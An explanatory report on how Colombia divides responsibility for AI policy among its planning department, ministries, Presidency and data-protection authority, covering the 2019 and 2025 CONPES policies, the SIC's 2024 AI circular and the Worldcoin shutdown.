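# Who is responsible for AI policy in Colombia: the planning department, the ministries, the Presidency and the data-protection authority

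## The government bodies involved and the first AI policy, 2019 to 2022

Five national bodies share responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Colombia. No single body has general authority over AI, and none of the five can give orders to the others. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts policy and tracks whether the others carry it out. The Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC) writes rules and pays for digital infrastructure, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias) funds research, and the Administrative Department of the Presidency (Dapre) coordinates on the president's behalf. The Superintendency of Industry and Commerce (SIC) enforces data-protection law, which applies to AI systems that process personal data.

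Two policies divide the tasks among the government bodies. Both come from the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), a cabinet-level council that the president chairs. Its numbered policy documents are also called CONPES. The first policy is CONPES 3975, *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), and its successor is CONPES 4144, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025).

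### What each body may do

A single law created both DNP and the council's forerunner in 1958. Under *Decreto 2189 de 2017*, DNP serves as the council's technical secretariat and in that role supports the president, who has the final word on national planning. The department also helps set priorities for public investment, according to *El Seguimiento de las Políticas Públicas en Colombia*, a paper Martínez Mejía wrote from a student placement in DNP's CONPES group. Its role in investment gives it more leverage over a ministry than drafting alone would.

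MinTIC works under Law 1341 of 2009, which Congress amended in 2019. The law commits the state to widening access to information technology, rolling out networks and training people to use them. The ministry also runs the digital government policy, writes the guidelines that other public bodies follow when they digitise their services, and manages the sector's fund. In AI policy, these powers give MinTIC strong influence over connectivity, data-sharing and public-sector standards, but no comparable influence over how banks or hospitals use AI models.

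MinCiencias is the youngest of the five. A law of January 2019 created it, but at the end of that year its predecessor Colciencias, an administrative department without a minister, was still doing the ministry's work. MinCiencias carries out policy through research grants.

Dapre assists the president and does not regulate any sector. Its influence comes from access to the president. An adviser in the Presidency can call ministers to a meeting and take a dispute to the president, who alone can settle it. Law 1581 of 2012 makes the SIC the data-protection authority and gives it the power to fine companies that mishandle personal data.

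### How a CONPES document comes about

The President of Colombia's *Decreto 1869 de 2017* sets out the rules, and the ministries and DNP have added working practices around them.

1. A member of the council, usually a minister, sends DNP a reasoned request. Since the Presidente de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 988 de 2018* (2018), autonomous constitutional bodies may ask as well. DNP can also start a document itself. Under Minvivienda's *Acompañamiento en la elaboración de documentos CONPES* (2023), the housing ministry's guide for its own staff, the ministry joins the drafting of a document it has proposed only after DNP has given the go-ahead.
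2. DNP coordinates the draft. The ministries supply the information and answer for its accuracy.
3. The participating bodies agree an action and follow-up plan. For each action the plan fixes a responsible body, a period, an indicative cost and the variables for tracking. Martínez Mejía adds that it should also have a baseline, yearly targets and a source of funds.
4. Ministries give their opinion on the text. The 2017 decree contains no public-comment stage, so any wider consultation rests on practice or on other rules. Drafts do not commit the government.
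5. After a preliminary meeting, the preCONPES, the council votes. Ministers and DNP's director always have a vote and may not send a deputy. Heads of administrative departments, such as Dapre, vote when the subject touches their own functions. Approval takes half of the voting members plus one.
6. Every body with a task reports progress twice a year, as of 30 June and 31 December, through an online system called SisCONPES, which DNP has run since 2016.

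DNP may correct an approved document with an addendum, but only if the objectives, scope, targets and recommendations stay the same. Changing any of these requires a new document and a new vote. In principle, a ministry that wants to drop a major commitment therefore has to go back to the full council.

### What such a document commits anyone to

The presidential decree defines the council as a body that advises the national government on economic and social development, so a plan it approves commits only the executive. Each plan assigns tasks to specific ministries, which must report on them every six months. The decree sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and CONPES 3975 makes delivery depend on the money each body receives. The council cannot impose duties on citizens or companies by approving a plan. A duty on a company requires a statute from Congress or a regulation based on one.

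Lawyers disagree about how much legal weight CONPES documents carry. Medina González (2016), in *La presencia del soft law en el derecho administrativo colombiano*, classes them as soft law, meaning instruments that guide conduct without formally binding anyone. She also argues that they carry much more weight in practice than the label suggests, and sometimes displace the ordinary sources of law. The Finance Ministry has given them much less weight. Dozens of municipalities sued over two CONPES documents of 2001 that divided national revenue among them, in a case that reached the Consejo de Estado (2013), the highest administrative court. The ministry argued that such documents are technical recommendations that take effect only through a later act, in this case the annual budget law. The lower court rejected the ministry's objection to its jurisdiction because it saw the resulting allocations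 as administrative acts that a judge could review. It then dismissed the municipalities' claims on other grounds.

According to Martínez Mejía, DNP's own legal office accepts that the council sometimes makes decisions as well as giving advice. But the lawsuit was about money that the council itself had allocated. A policy document like CONPES 3975 allocates no money directly, and its costs are only indicative, so it is probably closer to advice than to a decision.

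### The 2019 policy

The council approved CONPES 3975 on 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. The document dealt mainly with digital transformation, and preparing the country for AI was the last of its four objectives. DNP, MinTIC and Dapre put their names to it. MinCiencias was not yet operating, so the list of council members includes no science minister, and the research tasks went to Colciencias.

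Under the AI objective the council approved 21 actions on AI and related technologies, here grouped by lead body.

| Lead body | Actions | Examples, with the date due |
|---|---|---|
| MinTIC | 6 | Ethical framework for AI (November 2020); rules for data trusts, a way of pooling data under a common steward (December 2020) |
| DNP | 5 | Cybersecurity policy, jointly with the Presidency (March 2020); review of regulation affecting an AI market (December 2020) |
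| Presidency | 3 | Council of international experts (October 2020); help for supervisory bodies in setting up sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's eye (December 2022) |
| Colciencias | 3 | Permanent funding line for AI research (June 2020); plan for passing research on to companies (March 2021) |
| Commerce, labour and education ministries, and the training service SENA | 1 each | Study of AI's effect on jobs (December 2020); teacher training (September 2022) |

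The Presidency had a part in 11 of the 21 actions, including those it shared with others. The SIC had a part in one, the rules for data trusts. Even in DNP's review of regulation, the task of contributing on data protection went to the commerce ministry's regulation directorate rather than the SIC, which enforces the data-protection law.

The policy's principles help to explain this. CONPES wanted Colombia to become a laboratory for an AI market and wanted evidence of need before any new regulation that affected AI, so its plan left little for an enforcement body to do.

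Thirteen of the 21 actions were due by the end of 2020, little more than a year after approval, and only three ran into 2022. The whole policy, including digital transformation, was to cost about 121,619 million pesos, almost half of it in 2020. The summary gives a period of five years, but the budget and the last actions end in 2022. CONPES 4144 also treats the policy as having ended that year. DNP was to produce a closing report by 30 June 2023.

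### The ethical framework and the expert mission

The ethical framework has had the longest-lasting influence of anything produced in this period. The government published it in March 2021, four months late. According to *The Colombian case*, by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, officials based a first draft on a survey of similar efforts abroad, discussed it at roundtables with companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, and then incorporated the conclusions into the text.

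It has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of a system's decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the priority of children's rights, and social benefit. Each applies to the data, the algorithm and the conduct of the people who build or use the system. Eight tools accompany the principles, including privacy impact assessments, internal codes of ethics and a public register of algorithms modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. For each AI project in the register, the public body responsible describes how it uses AI, the ethical risks and how it is reducing them, and gives a contact for questions.

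The framework is not binding, and public bodies face no sanction for ignoring it. Muñoz and colleagues count this as an advantage. They expected publicity to encourage compliance, as public bodies competed for a good reputation and citizens asked questions through the register. They were writing in 2021, when there had been little time to see whether this would happen, and one of them, Guio, wrote the framework. Their paper is therefore better evidence of the framework's purpose than of its results.

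The council later took a less favorable view of the framework, noting in CONPES 4144 that it predates the boom in generative AI and that the country has no means of encouraging, checking or measuring the use of the framework's mechanisms. Some of those mechanisms did reappear in Decree 1263 of 2022, which sets guidelines and standards for digital transformation in the public sector.

The other initiative was a mission of ten international experts, who worked in 2021 and 2022 on talent, employment and sustainability. They were asked to show policymakers where AI was heading and how Colombia could prepare. Their three projects were an online platform for learning about AI, a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work, and a roadmap for using AI in ecologically sustainable development. The mission was advisory and had no say over how ministries divided their tasks.

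### The presidential office and the missing governance model

Within the Presidency, the unit responsible was the Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, the president's advisory office for economic affairs and digital transformation. It is the only presidential office listed as a participant in the summary of CONPES 3975. The council did not formally put the office in charge of the policy, but it came closest to leading it, because the Presidency was involved in more than half of the AI actions and MinTIC had to coordinate with the Presidency on most of its own.

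In 2021 the Presidency was also setting up an AI task force to carry out the AI policy and help public bodies use the technology. Muñoz and colleagues describe an ethicist as one of its key members, responsible for ensuring that the projects the task force took part in followed ethical principles.

Arrangements like these depend heavily on the president, and Duque left office in August 2022, in the policy's last year. It is unclear how much of the advisory office survived the change. Dapre as a whole signed CONPES 4144 under Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro. In 2023 the new government formed an informal coordinating group, the Interinstitutional AI table, made up of the Presidency, DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and the foreign ministry. The council did not mention any particular presidential adviser in its description of the group.

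Studies by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Colombia joined in 2020, had identified a formal coordinating body, the Technical Committee for Digital Transformation and Economy, which was part of the national competitiveness system. But a 2023 decree changed the structure and scope of such committees, and CONPES concluded that Colombia needed bodies with clear powers to promote and coordinate ethical AI and to check compliance.

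One of the 2019 policy's 14 principles called for mechanisms to help state bodies coordinate, but none of its 21 actions set up a coordinating body for AI. DNP could record whether MinTIC had finished the ethical framework on time, but no one was responsible for deciding what should happen when two bodies' AI work overlapped, or when no body was responsible for a new use of the technology. More than five years after the policy, the council acknowledged in CONPES 4144 that the country still had no framework to formalise AI governance.

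## How the 2025 national policy was made and how it divides the work

According to CONPES, Gustavo Petro's government began coordinating its AI work in 2023 through the informal Interinstitutional AI table, which Dapre and DNP led. Decree 2212, which changed the formal committees that same year, set new rules for the whole National Competitiveness and Innovation System. AI was probably not the reason for the decree, which is part of the commerce-sector regulations and deals with competitiveness policy in general.

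### The AI roadmap

In January 2024 the ICT minister, Mauricio Lizcano, announced joint work on a new CONPES document about AI. On 12 February the science minister, Yesenia Olaya, presented the AI roadmap, which MinCiencias had written. In its launch statement, *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the ministry said it would join MinTIC in asking DNP for technical support with the CONPES document. Olaya wanted the new document to reflect the roadmap's actions and hoped the council would approve it in August 2024.

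MinCiencias' *Hoja de ruta adopción ética y sostenible de inteligencia artificial Colombia*, the roadmap itself, has one headline target: by 2033, half of the country's organisations should have adopted AI responsibly, up from 21%. It sorts 130 ideas into five areas:

- **Ethics and governance:** research on regulation, transparent algorithms, ethics audits and public participation.
- **Education, research and innovation:** AI in school and university courses, research centres, and joint work between universities and companies.
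- **Data and organisations:** responsible data management and AI tools for business decisions.
- **Innovative and emerging industries:** automation, connected sensors and digital models of industrial processes.
- **Privacy, cybersecurity and defence:** surveillance, environmental monitoring and early warning of disasters.

The last area has a misleading name. Twenty-five of its 30 ideas concern natural resources, waste, air and water quality, city planning or natural disasters, and the other five concern surveillance systems. None is about protecting personal data, although the area on data and organisations includes privacy by design.

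On governance, the ministry proposed regulatory sandboxes, research into rules for classifying high-risk systems, a register of audit results, a citizens' advisory council on technology, and a national body or committee to support ethics audits. It also reproduced 13 OECD recommendations on AI in the public sector, including lasting leadership at the centre of government and within individual institutions to guide and supervise how public bodies adopt AI. MinCiencias wanted better coordination within the national government, and between it and Congress, the courts, local governments and outside groups, partly so that Colombia could take agreed positions in international talks.

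The action plan does not assign any of this work to specific bodies. MinCiencias listed the bodies with an interest in each area, but the list for ethics and governance includes 19 ministries, Dapre, the statistics office and the tax authority, which is close to the whole executive. As the science ministry, MinCiencias also cannot give orders to other ministries. A CONPES document was needed to turn the roadmap into tasks that DNP could track.

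### Drafting and consultation

The ministries held two kinds of consultation before they had a public draft. In April 2024 MinCiencias organised meetings in several regions, including in Tumaco and Bucaramanga, with help from DNP's digital development directorate and the Presidency's digital transformation office, according to MinCiencias' *Informe diálogos regionales inteligencia artificial*. The meetings were meant to find out how well people in different parts of the country knew and used AI, not to test specific policy proposals.

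The government also held technical roundtables on the policy. CONPES reports more than 15, with 150 representatives of different sectors and over 200 proposed actions. These figures don't show how far the participants changed the text.

DNP published a draft on 6 August 2024 and gave the public until 15 August to comment. The same day, nine civil-society and academic organisations and a university professor asked for an extension to 28 August. They said the government had worked on the document for more than seven months and was giving the public less than a working week. One of the organisations had attended a consultation in May, but said the session was narrowly about implementation and gave it no chance to raise wider concerns. The groups were particularly worried about personal data, public bodies' use of AI and the effects on human rights.

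The groups' legal position was fairly weak, because the rules for CONPES documents set no minimum period for public comment. They relied instead on a 15-day period for draft regulations awaiting the president's signature, and presented it as good practice. Their practical argument was stronger, since a policy with about a hundred actions is hard to assess in nine days, especially for organisations that have to agree a joint position first.

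The cover of the draft for CONPES named DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and "other entities". The cover of the approved policy also named Dapre and the defence, labour, commerce and education ministries. The council approved the policy on 14 February 2025, six months after the date Olaya had hoped for.

### What the council thought was wrong

CONPES found no formal governance framework, only informal arrangements such as the Interinstitutional AI table and the meetings MinCiencias held around its roadmap. No instrument set the scope or institutional rank of either.

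No one had worked out how these groups should relate to existing committees, either. Colombia has a governance model for public data infrastructure, set up by decree in 2022, as well as a national digital security committee, a national bioethics council and the competitiveness system. An AI project in a public hospital could concern several of them. The council also noted that no one had clearly decided how companies, local governments, universities, civil society and other branches of the state would take part.

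International rankings are more favourable. In the 2023 *Government AI Readiness Index* by the consultancy Oxford Insights, Colombia scored 74.98 out of 100 for governance, compared with 35.28 for its technology sector. A Latin American index gave it 73.21 for governance and 35.04 for research, development and adoption. The council attributed the good governance scores mainly to Colombia's existing laws and policies on matters such as data protection, cybersecurity and regulatory experiments. The rankings do not contradict the diagnosis, because a country can score well for having such rules while its ministries still lack an agreed way to apply them to AI.

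The council's remedy was a governance model, to be backed by a legal instrument. The council did not create a new AI agency or assign that role to an existing body, and it left open whether AI needed a dedicated public institution.

### Who does what on governance

The policy has 106 actions under six objectives. The six actions under the first objective, on governance and ethics, set out how the bodies are supposed to work together.

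| Lead body | Task | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dapre | Define and implement the governance model, then fix it in a legal instrument | 2025 |
| Dapre | Write or adopt rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice for national public bodies that use or develop AI | 2025 |
| MinCiencias | Create a national advisory council of AI experts | 2025 |
| MinCiencias | Prepare recommendations for companies, universities and private research organisations | 2025 |
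| DNP | Build capacity to anticipate developments in AI, along with ways to coordinate and track the policy | 2025 |
| DNP | Bring local governments into the evaluation and updating of the policy and the governance model | 2028–2030 |

Dapre, DNP, MinTIC and MinCiencias each have a part in all six tasks, so a body that leads one task supports others. This should encourage the four to cooperate, but it also makes it easier to blame someone else for a delay. MinTIC leads none of the tasks. The foreign ministry, the fifth member of the Interinstitutional AI table, does not appear in any of the 106 actions, even though the council found that Colombia needed a stronger role in international discussions of AI.

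Designing the governance model is the most important of these tasks. CONPES told Dapre that the model must at least include ways to coordinate, monitor and evaluate the national policy. The monitoring had to cover the policy's ethical impact, its effect on fundamental rights, the representation of the regions and the model's own performance. Dapre also had to involve local governments, companies, academics and civil society in designing and running the model.

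The DNP task in the fifth row overlaps with this. In the same year, DNP was also to design mechanisms for coordinating, implementing and tracking the policy. One sensible division would be for Dapre to decide who sits on the coordinating bodies and for DNP to run the reporting system, but the policy does not specify this, so the two bodies would have to agree on it.

Local governments may contribute to the governance model from the start, but DNP's strategy for involving them in its evaluation does not begin until 2028, halfway through the policy's 2025 to 2030 period.

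### The other hundred actions

Outside governance, MinTIC has by far the largest share of the work. The table below shows how many actions each body leads and their cost in millions of pesos. MinTIC's figure includes one study it co-leads with the National Spectrum Agency.

| Objective | MinTIC | DNP | MinCiencias | Dapre | SIC | Others | Total | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
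| Governance and ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 634 |
| Data and infrastructure | 18 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 284,148 |
| Research and innovation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11,160 |
| Skills and public understanding | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 18,522 |
| Risks and unwanted effects | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 7,759 |
| Use and adoption | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 29 | 157,050 |
| **Total** | **28** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **2** | **50** | **106** | **479,273** |

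MinTIC's infrastructure work includes a national AI computing strategy, which runs to 2030, and regional data and computing centres, due in 2027. It must also set conditions for using radio spectrum so that wireless networks can reach rural areas and support AI applications. By 2026, it will reorganise the service that connects public databases and write interoperability standards with the National Digital Agency so that different bodies' systems can exchange data.

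MinTIC's other large area is digital security. In 2025 it must update the government's information security and privacy model and draw up a technical model of minimum security capabilities. A third task, due in 2026, is to update the national digital security model, with recommendations for private companies. The council describes the three tasks in very similar language, and two of them contain advice for the private sector, so MinTIC may find it simpler to treat them as one project. The ministry also has until 2028 to update the standards that public bodies follow when they report AI-related security incidents.

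MinCiencias works mainly through funding and incentives. Its tasks include a joint call for research projects by 2026, regional research centres by 2029, and a proposal, due in 2025, to give AI projects priority for research tax benefits. It is also responsible for an instrument to speed up the building of very large data centres, due in 2026, which looks closer to MinTIC's field.

Dapre also has four tasks outside governance. One is a data trust for moving personal data between services, due in 2026. It follows up on the rules that the 2019 policy had requested from MinTIC. The others are an infrastructure strategy for the public sector, a campaign about false information produced with AI, and guidance for public bodies on safe use. Counting its supporting roles, Dapre has a part in 21 of the 106 actions. The Presidency had a part in 11 of the 21 AI actions in 2019, so its share has fallen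 from about half to about a fifth, while its responsibility for governance has become more explicit.

The remaining 50 actions belong to 22 other bodies. The energy, labour and culture ministries lead five each, on subjects including electricity prices, the protection of workers and the use of AI in museums. Most of these actions apply AI in a ministry's own field, where a central AI body would have little expertise.

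### Where the money goes

The total budget is 479,273 million pesos, or 115.9 million US dollars according to *Colombia National AI Policy*, a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership. Of this, 59% goes to data and infrastructure, 33% to use and adoption, and only 2.3% to research and innovation, even though the policy's general objective begins with research.

Governance gets 0.13%, or roughly 150,000 dollars for six actions. Writing a decree and convening a committee take staff time more than investment, so the low figure does not by itself show neglect. But the money is also meant to cover mechanisms for monitoring ethics and fundamental rights, which would need specialists for years.

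CONPES breaks the costs down by objective rather than by lead body. MinTIC leads 18 of the 30 infrastructure actions, so it probably controls the largest share of the money. But the number of actions is a poor measure of spending, because a regional computing centre costs far more than a guide to synthetic data and each counts as one action.

There is also no common AI fund. Each body estimated the cost of its own actions and must find the money within the national budget and its sector's medium-term spending limits. The council asked them all to give the policy priority, but a ministry facing cuts can still postpone its AI actions without taking the decision back to the other ministries, even if their work depends on those actions.

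### Who leads the policy

In the introduction to the approved policy, CONPES says that MinTIC and MinCiencias will lead the government's actions, but the action plan assigns the governance model to Dapre. DNP and the two ministries make the final recommendations to the council, and DNP is also responsible for gathering and publishing progress reports. Access Partnership names DNP and MinTIC as the policy's leaders.

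These statements are compatible if MinTIC and MinCiencias, which asked for the policy, lead on its technical content while Dapre arranges the coordination and DNP tracks the results. The drafters probably intended this division, and it fits the legal powers of the four bodies. But the policy never sets it out, and it does not explain what the two ministries could do as leaders when Dapre or another ministry disagrees.

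The text is inconsistent in other places too. The introduction gives the period as 2024 to 2030, but the section on tracking gives it as 2025 to 2030. That section also refers to eight six-monthly reports but lists twelve dates. The recommendations include a request that the education ministry provide technical assistance to local authorities by 2027, but this task is missing from the list of 106 actions. These errors are small, but they suggest that no one fully reconciled the contributions of the different bodies, and the conflicting statements about leadership may have the same cause.

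Sharing responsibility for AI lets each body use its own expertise and existing powers, without waiting for Congress to create an agency. The health ministry knows more about hospitals than MinTIC does, and the labour ministry already has the contacts and powers it needs to work on retraining. A single lead ministry might favour its own field, as MinTIC could with connectivity or MinCiencias with research. With 27 lead bodies, work can also continue in some sectors when one body stalls.

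The case against this division of work is clearest in computing infrastructure. Dapre is to write a strategy for the public sector, MinTIC a national strategy and another for regional centres, MinCiencias an instrument for very large data centres, and the energy ministry a strategy for its own sector. Some of these bodies support each other's projects, and the council wants the national and energy strategies to fit within the state's data infrastructure. But the plan gives none of the four the authority to decide which project comes first or to stop two of them from paying for the same thing.

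Dapre could settle such disputes better than a ministry because it can take them to the president. But its priorities change with the president's, and the policy runs to 2030, well beyond the end of Petro's term in August 2026. A legal instrument would have given the arrangement some protection against a change of government.

On balance, the division of tasks is easier to defend than the lack of a clear final decision-maker. Sector ministries can reasonably run their own AI projects, but someone has to resolve conflicts between them. The council left the choice of who would do this to the governance model, due in 2025. At least 18 other actions were due to finish the same year, which meant much of the early work would have to go ahead before the bodies had agreed how to coordinate it.

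## The data-protection authority as the body that can impose sanctions

The SIC leads only two of the 106 actions in CONPES 4144, but it is the only one of the five national bodies that can punish a company for how an AI system uses personal data. Congress gave it this power in 2012, so it could act without waiting for Dapre's governance model.

A commerce regulator supervises much of the AI in Colombia because most AI systems process information about people. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley Estatutaria 1581 de 2012* (2012) covers any information that someone could link to an identifiable person, and it counts collecting, storing, using, sharing and deleting it as processing. The law never mentions AI, but it applies to an app that screens job applicants and to a camera that recognises residents' faces.

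Only the law's general principles apply to databases for national security, intelligence, money-laundering controls, journalism and purely domestic use. The SIC therefore has little authority over a military surveillance system.

### Powers and limits

The SIC acts through a data-protection office under a deputy superintendent. The office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, although people must first complain to the company, which has 15 working days to answer and can take another eight. The SIC can demand information, order a company to correct or delete data, and block data temporarily when someone's fundamental rights are at clear risk. If it finds a breach, it has four sanctions:

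- a fine of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, which it can repeat while the breach continues
- suspension of data processing for up to six months, with a list of corrections
- temporary closure of the processing, if the company has not made the corrections by the end of the suspension
- immediate and permanent closure of an operation that processes sensitive data, such as health or biometric data.

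The maximum fine is tied to the minimum wage, which is 1,750,905 pesos a month in 2026, according to El Cronista's *La SIC lanza una advertencia tras el aumento del salario mínimo*. That makes the maximum fine about 3,502 million pesos, up from 2,847 million in 2025. The government had to issue a transitional decree after the Consejo de Estado reviewed the wage rise, but the decree kept the increase, according to El Cronista's *Salario mínimo 2026 en Colombia*.

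The ceiling on data-protection fines is low by the SIC's own standards. The *Informe de Empalme*, a handover report with figures up to March 2026, lists 20 decisions on restrictive business practices with fines totalling 115,551 million pesos. The average of almost 5,800 million per case is well above the largest single fine for a data-protection breach, although one competition case can involve several companies. For a large technology company, an order to stop processing data is probably a much greater threat than the fine.

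The SIC can sanction only private parties. When it suspects that a public authority has broken the law, it must send the case to the Procuraduría, the Inspector General's office, which investigates misconduct by public officials. The law does not give the Procuraduría the SIC's power to suspend or close data processing. This is a serious gap for AI policy because CONPES 4144 encourages public bodies to use more AI. If a ministry misused personal data in a system for allocating benefits, the SIC could not fine the ministry or shut the system down as a sanction.

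Law 1266 of 2008 governs credit data, under two supervisors. The financial superintendency oversees banks and the other institutions it regulates, and the SIC oversees everyone else who handles credit records. A bank that uses an AI model can therefore answer to the financial superintendency for the credit histories in it and to the SIC for the other customer data.

### The 2024 circular on AI

On 21 August 2024 the superintendency set out how these laws apply to AI. The SIC's *Circular 2 de 2024* (2024), usually called External Circular 002, cites a Constitutional Court ruling from the same year that any AI system must comply with both data laws. It has ten instructions for anyone who processes personal data to develop, deploy or use AI:

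1. Check that the processing can achieve its aim, that no equally effective but less intrusive option exists, that the aim is constitutional, and that the harm to data rights does not outweigh the benefits.
2. If the possible harm is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, do not process the data, or take precautions.
3. Run a system to identify, measure, control and monitor risks.
4. Before designing a system that is likely to put people at high risk, write a privacy impact study that describes the processing, the risks and the safeguards.
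5. Use data that are true, complete, accurate, up to date, verifiable and understandable.
6. Build privacy into the design. One way is differential privacy, a set of mathematical techniques for analysing a dataset without revealing information about the individuals in it.
7. Tell people how you process their data whenever they ask.
8. Protect the data from unauthorised access, tampering, destruction, misuse and disclosure, with measures that the authorities can audit.
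9. Do not assume that personal data are free to use because they are on the internet. Private, semi-private and sensitive data still require the person's prior, informed authorisation.
10. Have strategies, which you can demonstrate, for guaranteeing people's rights under the two data laws.

The rule on internet data could have the widest consequences. A developer that trains a language model on web pages can hardly ask permission from everyone mentioned on those pages, so a strict reading of the rule would make much of this training unlawful wherever Colombian law applies.

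A circular is not itself a law, as the law firm Dentons notes in *New External Circular No. 002 issued by the SIC* (2024), but Law 1581 requires companies to follow the SIC's instructions, so a company that ignores them can face sanctions. The SIC cannot use a circular to forbid what the statute allows. One commenter objected on these grounds to a draft circular on political marketing, which banned certain profiles of voters even though the law lets people consent to the use of data about their political opinions. The SIC accepted the objection in part.

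### What a lender would have to show

Suppose an online lender that is not a bank wants to score applicants with a model that uses their income, repayment history and phone contacts. Before launch, it needs their informed authorisation and a reason for using each kind of data. If income and repayment history predict defaults just as well without the contacts, the contacts fail the necessity test. The lender also has to check the training data for errors and adopt security measures. It will probably need a privacy impact study, since a wrong score can lead to someone being denied a loan. It cannot fill gaps in an application with personal details from social media unless the applicant has agreed.

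After launch, the lender must keep monitoring the risks, answer applicants who ask what it does with their data, and correct mistakes. It must also be able to prove all this if the SIC asks. Two later rules also apply to this lender. In September 2025, the SIC's *Circular Externa No. 001 de 2025* added instructions for companies that offer credit and small deposits through digital technology. Law 2573 of 2026, on identity theft, requires credit databases to flag people who report being impersonated, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars. The flag may not lower their credit score, so a lender would break the law by using a model that treated it as a warning sign.

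The circular is less useful to an applicant whose only complaint is that the decision was wrong. None of its ten instructions requires the lender to explain a refusal, have a person review it, or test whether the model treats different groups fairly, although a footnote lists human bias and technical failures among the risks to plan for. The accuracy rule applies to the data that go into the model, so a lender could follow it and still have a model that makes poor predictions.

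### The World case

The SIC used its strongest sanction against World Foundation, formerly Worldcoin Foundation, and the developer Tools for Humanity. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the companies started operating in Colombia in the first half of 2024. They photographed people's irises with a device called the Orb and paid them for taking part. Participants could also get a World ID, a digital credential meant to prove that its holder is a real person. By September 2025, nearly two million people in Colombia had registered with World, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

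On 3 October 2025 the SIC's investigations directorate ordered the immediate and permanent closure of the operation and the deletion of all sensitive data, including the codes derived from the iris images. It found that the companies lacked:

- proper data policies
- procedures for people who wanted to exercise their data rights
- adequate security for sensitive data
- valid authorisation from the people they scanned.

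The SIC objected mainly to how World obtained consent. It held that people cannot freely consent to biometric processing when payment sways their decision, and that World had not clearly explained what it would do with the data. It also held that encrypting or fragmenting data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. This reasoning could affect other biometric systems, including ones that never store a complete image.

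The companies appealed, and on 18 June 2026 the deputy superintendent's office upheld the order in full. No further appeal is possible within the SIC, though administrative courts can review its decisions. Moss describes the order as a ban on all processing of personal data in Colombia, while Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026) describes it as closing the companies' processing of sensitive data. The narrower description better fits Law 1581, which allows immediate and permanent closure only for operations involving sensitive data.

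The case shows that the SIC can stop a large foreign company's operation, but the first order came about a year and a half after the first scans, and the appeal decision took more than eight months after that. Other cases have taken longer. The SIC's *Resolución número 1532 de 2024* (2024) imposed a sanction in January 2024 in a case with a 2020 file number. Deletion may also be hard to check if copies of the data are on servers abroad, where the SIC has to ask foreign authorities for help.

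### The SIC's tasks under the national policy

The SIC is the lead body for two tasks. The first is a comparative study, due in 2025, of how to keep Colombia's data-protection law up to date as AI develops. CONPES told the SIC to work on it with MinTIC, Dapre, DNP, the defence ministry and the military command. The second is an annual report, from 2026 to 2030, on AI's possible harm to privacy. It is unclear whether the SIC has finished the study or published the first report.

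The SIC is to base the annual report on security incidents in the national register of databases, so the report will mostly cover leaks and unauthorised access. Much of what went wrong in the World case, such as invalid consent and vague purposes, would not appear because it can happen without a security breach. The report would be more complete if it also drew on complaints and sanctions.

The SIC also supports other bodies' projects. The closest to its own work is Dapre's data trust for moving personal data between services, which MinTIC, DNP and the commerce ministry are also to support. The SIC has supporting roles in MinTIC's update of the national digital security model and in work on AI and intellectual property.

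### Independence and the limits of data law

Critics of giving the SIC a central role in AI can point to its ties to the executive. It belongs to the commerce sector, and the president appoints the superintendent. *Decreto 2153 de 1992* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 1992) gave it administrative, financial and budgetary autonomy, but *Decreto 4886 de 2011* (Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo, 2011) repealed that provision. A president can also reorganise the SIC without going to Congress, as one did with the 2011 decree and another did in 2022.

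The SIC has some protection. A 2007 law made it a separate legal entity, and Law 1581 requires it to have a data-protection office. When the Constitutional Court reviewed Law 1581 in 2011, it described the superintendencies as technical bodies attached to the executive but found that the SIC's data-protection functions met international standards.

The SIC's ties to the executive probably matter little in a case like World's, but they matter more when the government has a direct interest in the outcome. In January of 2026, an election year, the SIC's *Circular Externa No. 002 de 2026* (2026) set rules for using personal data in political advertising. The SIC, whose head the president appoints, was therefore telling the president's opponents how they could use voters' data. This does not show that the SIC favoured anyone, but all parties would find a more independent authority easier to trust.

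A second objection is that many AI harms involve no personal data. A faulty model could damage a power grid or give farmers bad advice without processing any. The SIC's consumer-protection and competition powers cover some of these cases, for example if a company makes false claims about an AI product, but they do not give it general authority over AI.

Defenders of the SIC's role can argue that it already has investigators, legal powers and a record of using them. The World case supports this, and no other body in the national policy has comparable powers over personal data across most of the private sector. This is a good reason to keep the SIC in charge of data protection in AI, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for AI as a whole. The SIC would need a new law to take on that wider role, and even in data protection it cannot sanction public bodies.

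### The failed reform and the SIC's work in 2026

Congress had a chance to update the SIC's powers when the House received a bill to reform Law 1581 on 12 August 2025, published in the Gaceta del Congreso as *Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria número 214 de 2025 Cámara* (2025). According to Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA* (2026), a reform bill filed that month aimed to bring Colombian law closer to the European Union's data-protection regulation. The House combined the bill with another and had a report ready for the second debate by November, as the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para segundo debate* (2025) shows. The constitution requires Congress to pass a statutory law within a single legislative year, so the bill had until 20 June 2026, but it did not become law.

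Semana also reports that Congress shelved a proposal for fines of up to 5% of annual income for breaches in dealings between businesses. A 5% fine would exceed the current maximum for any company with annual income above about 70,000 million pesos.

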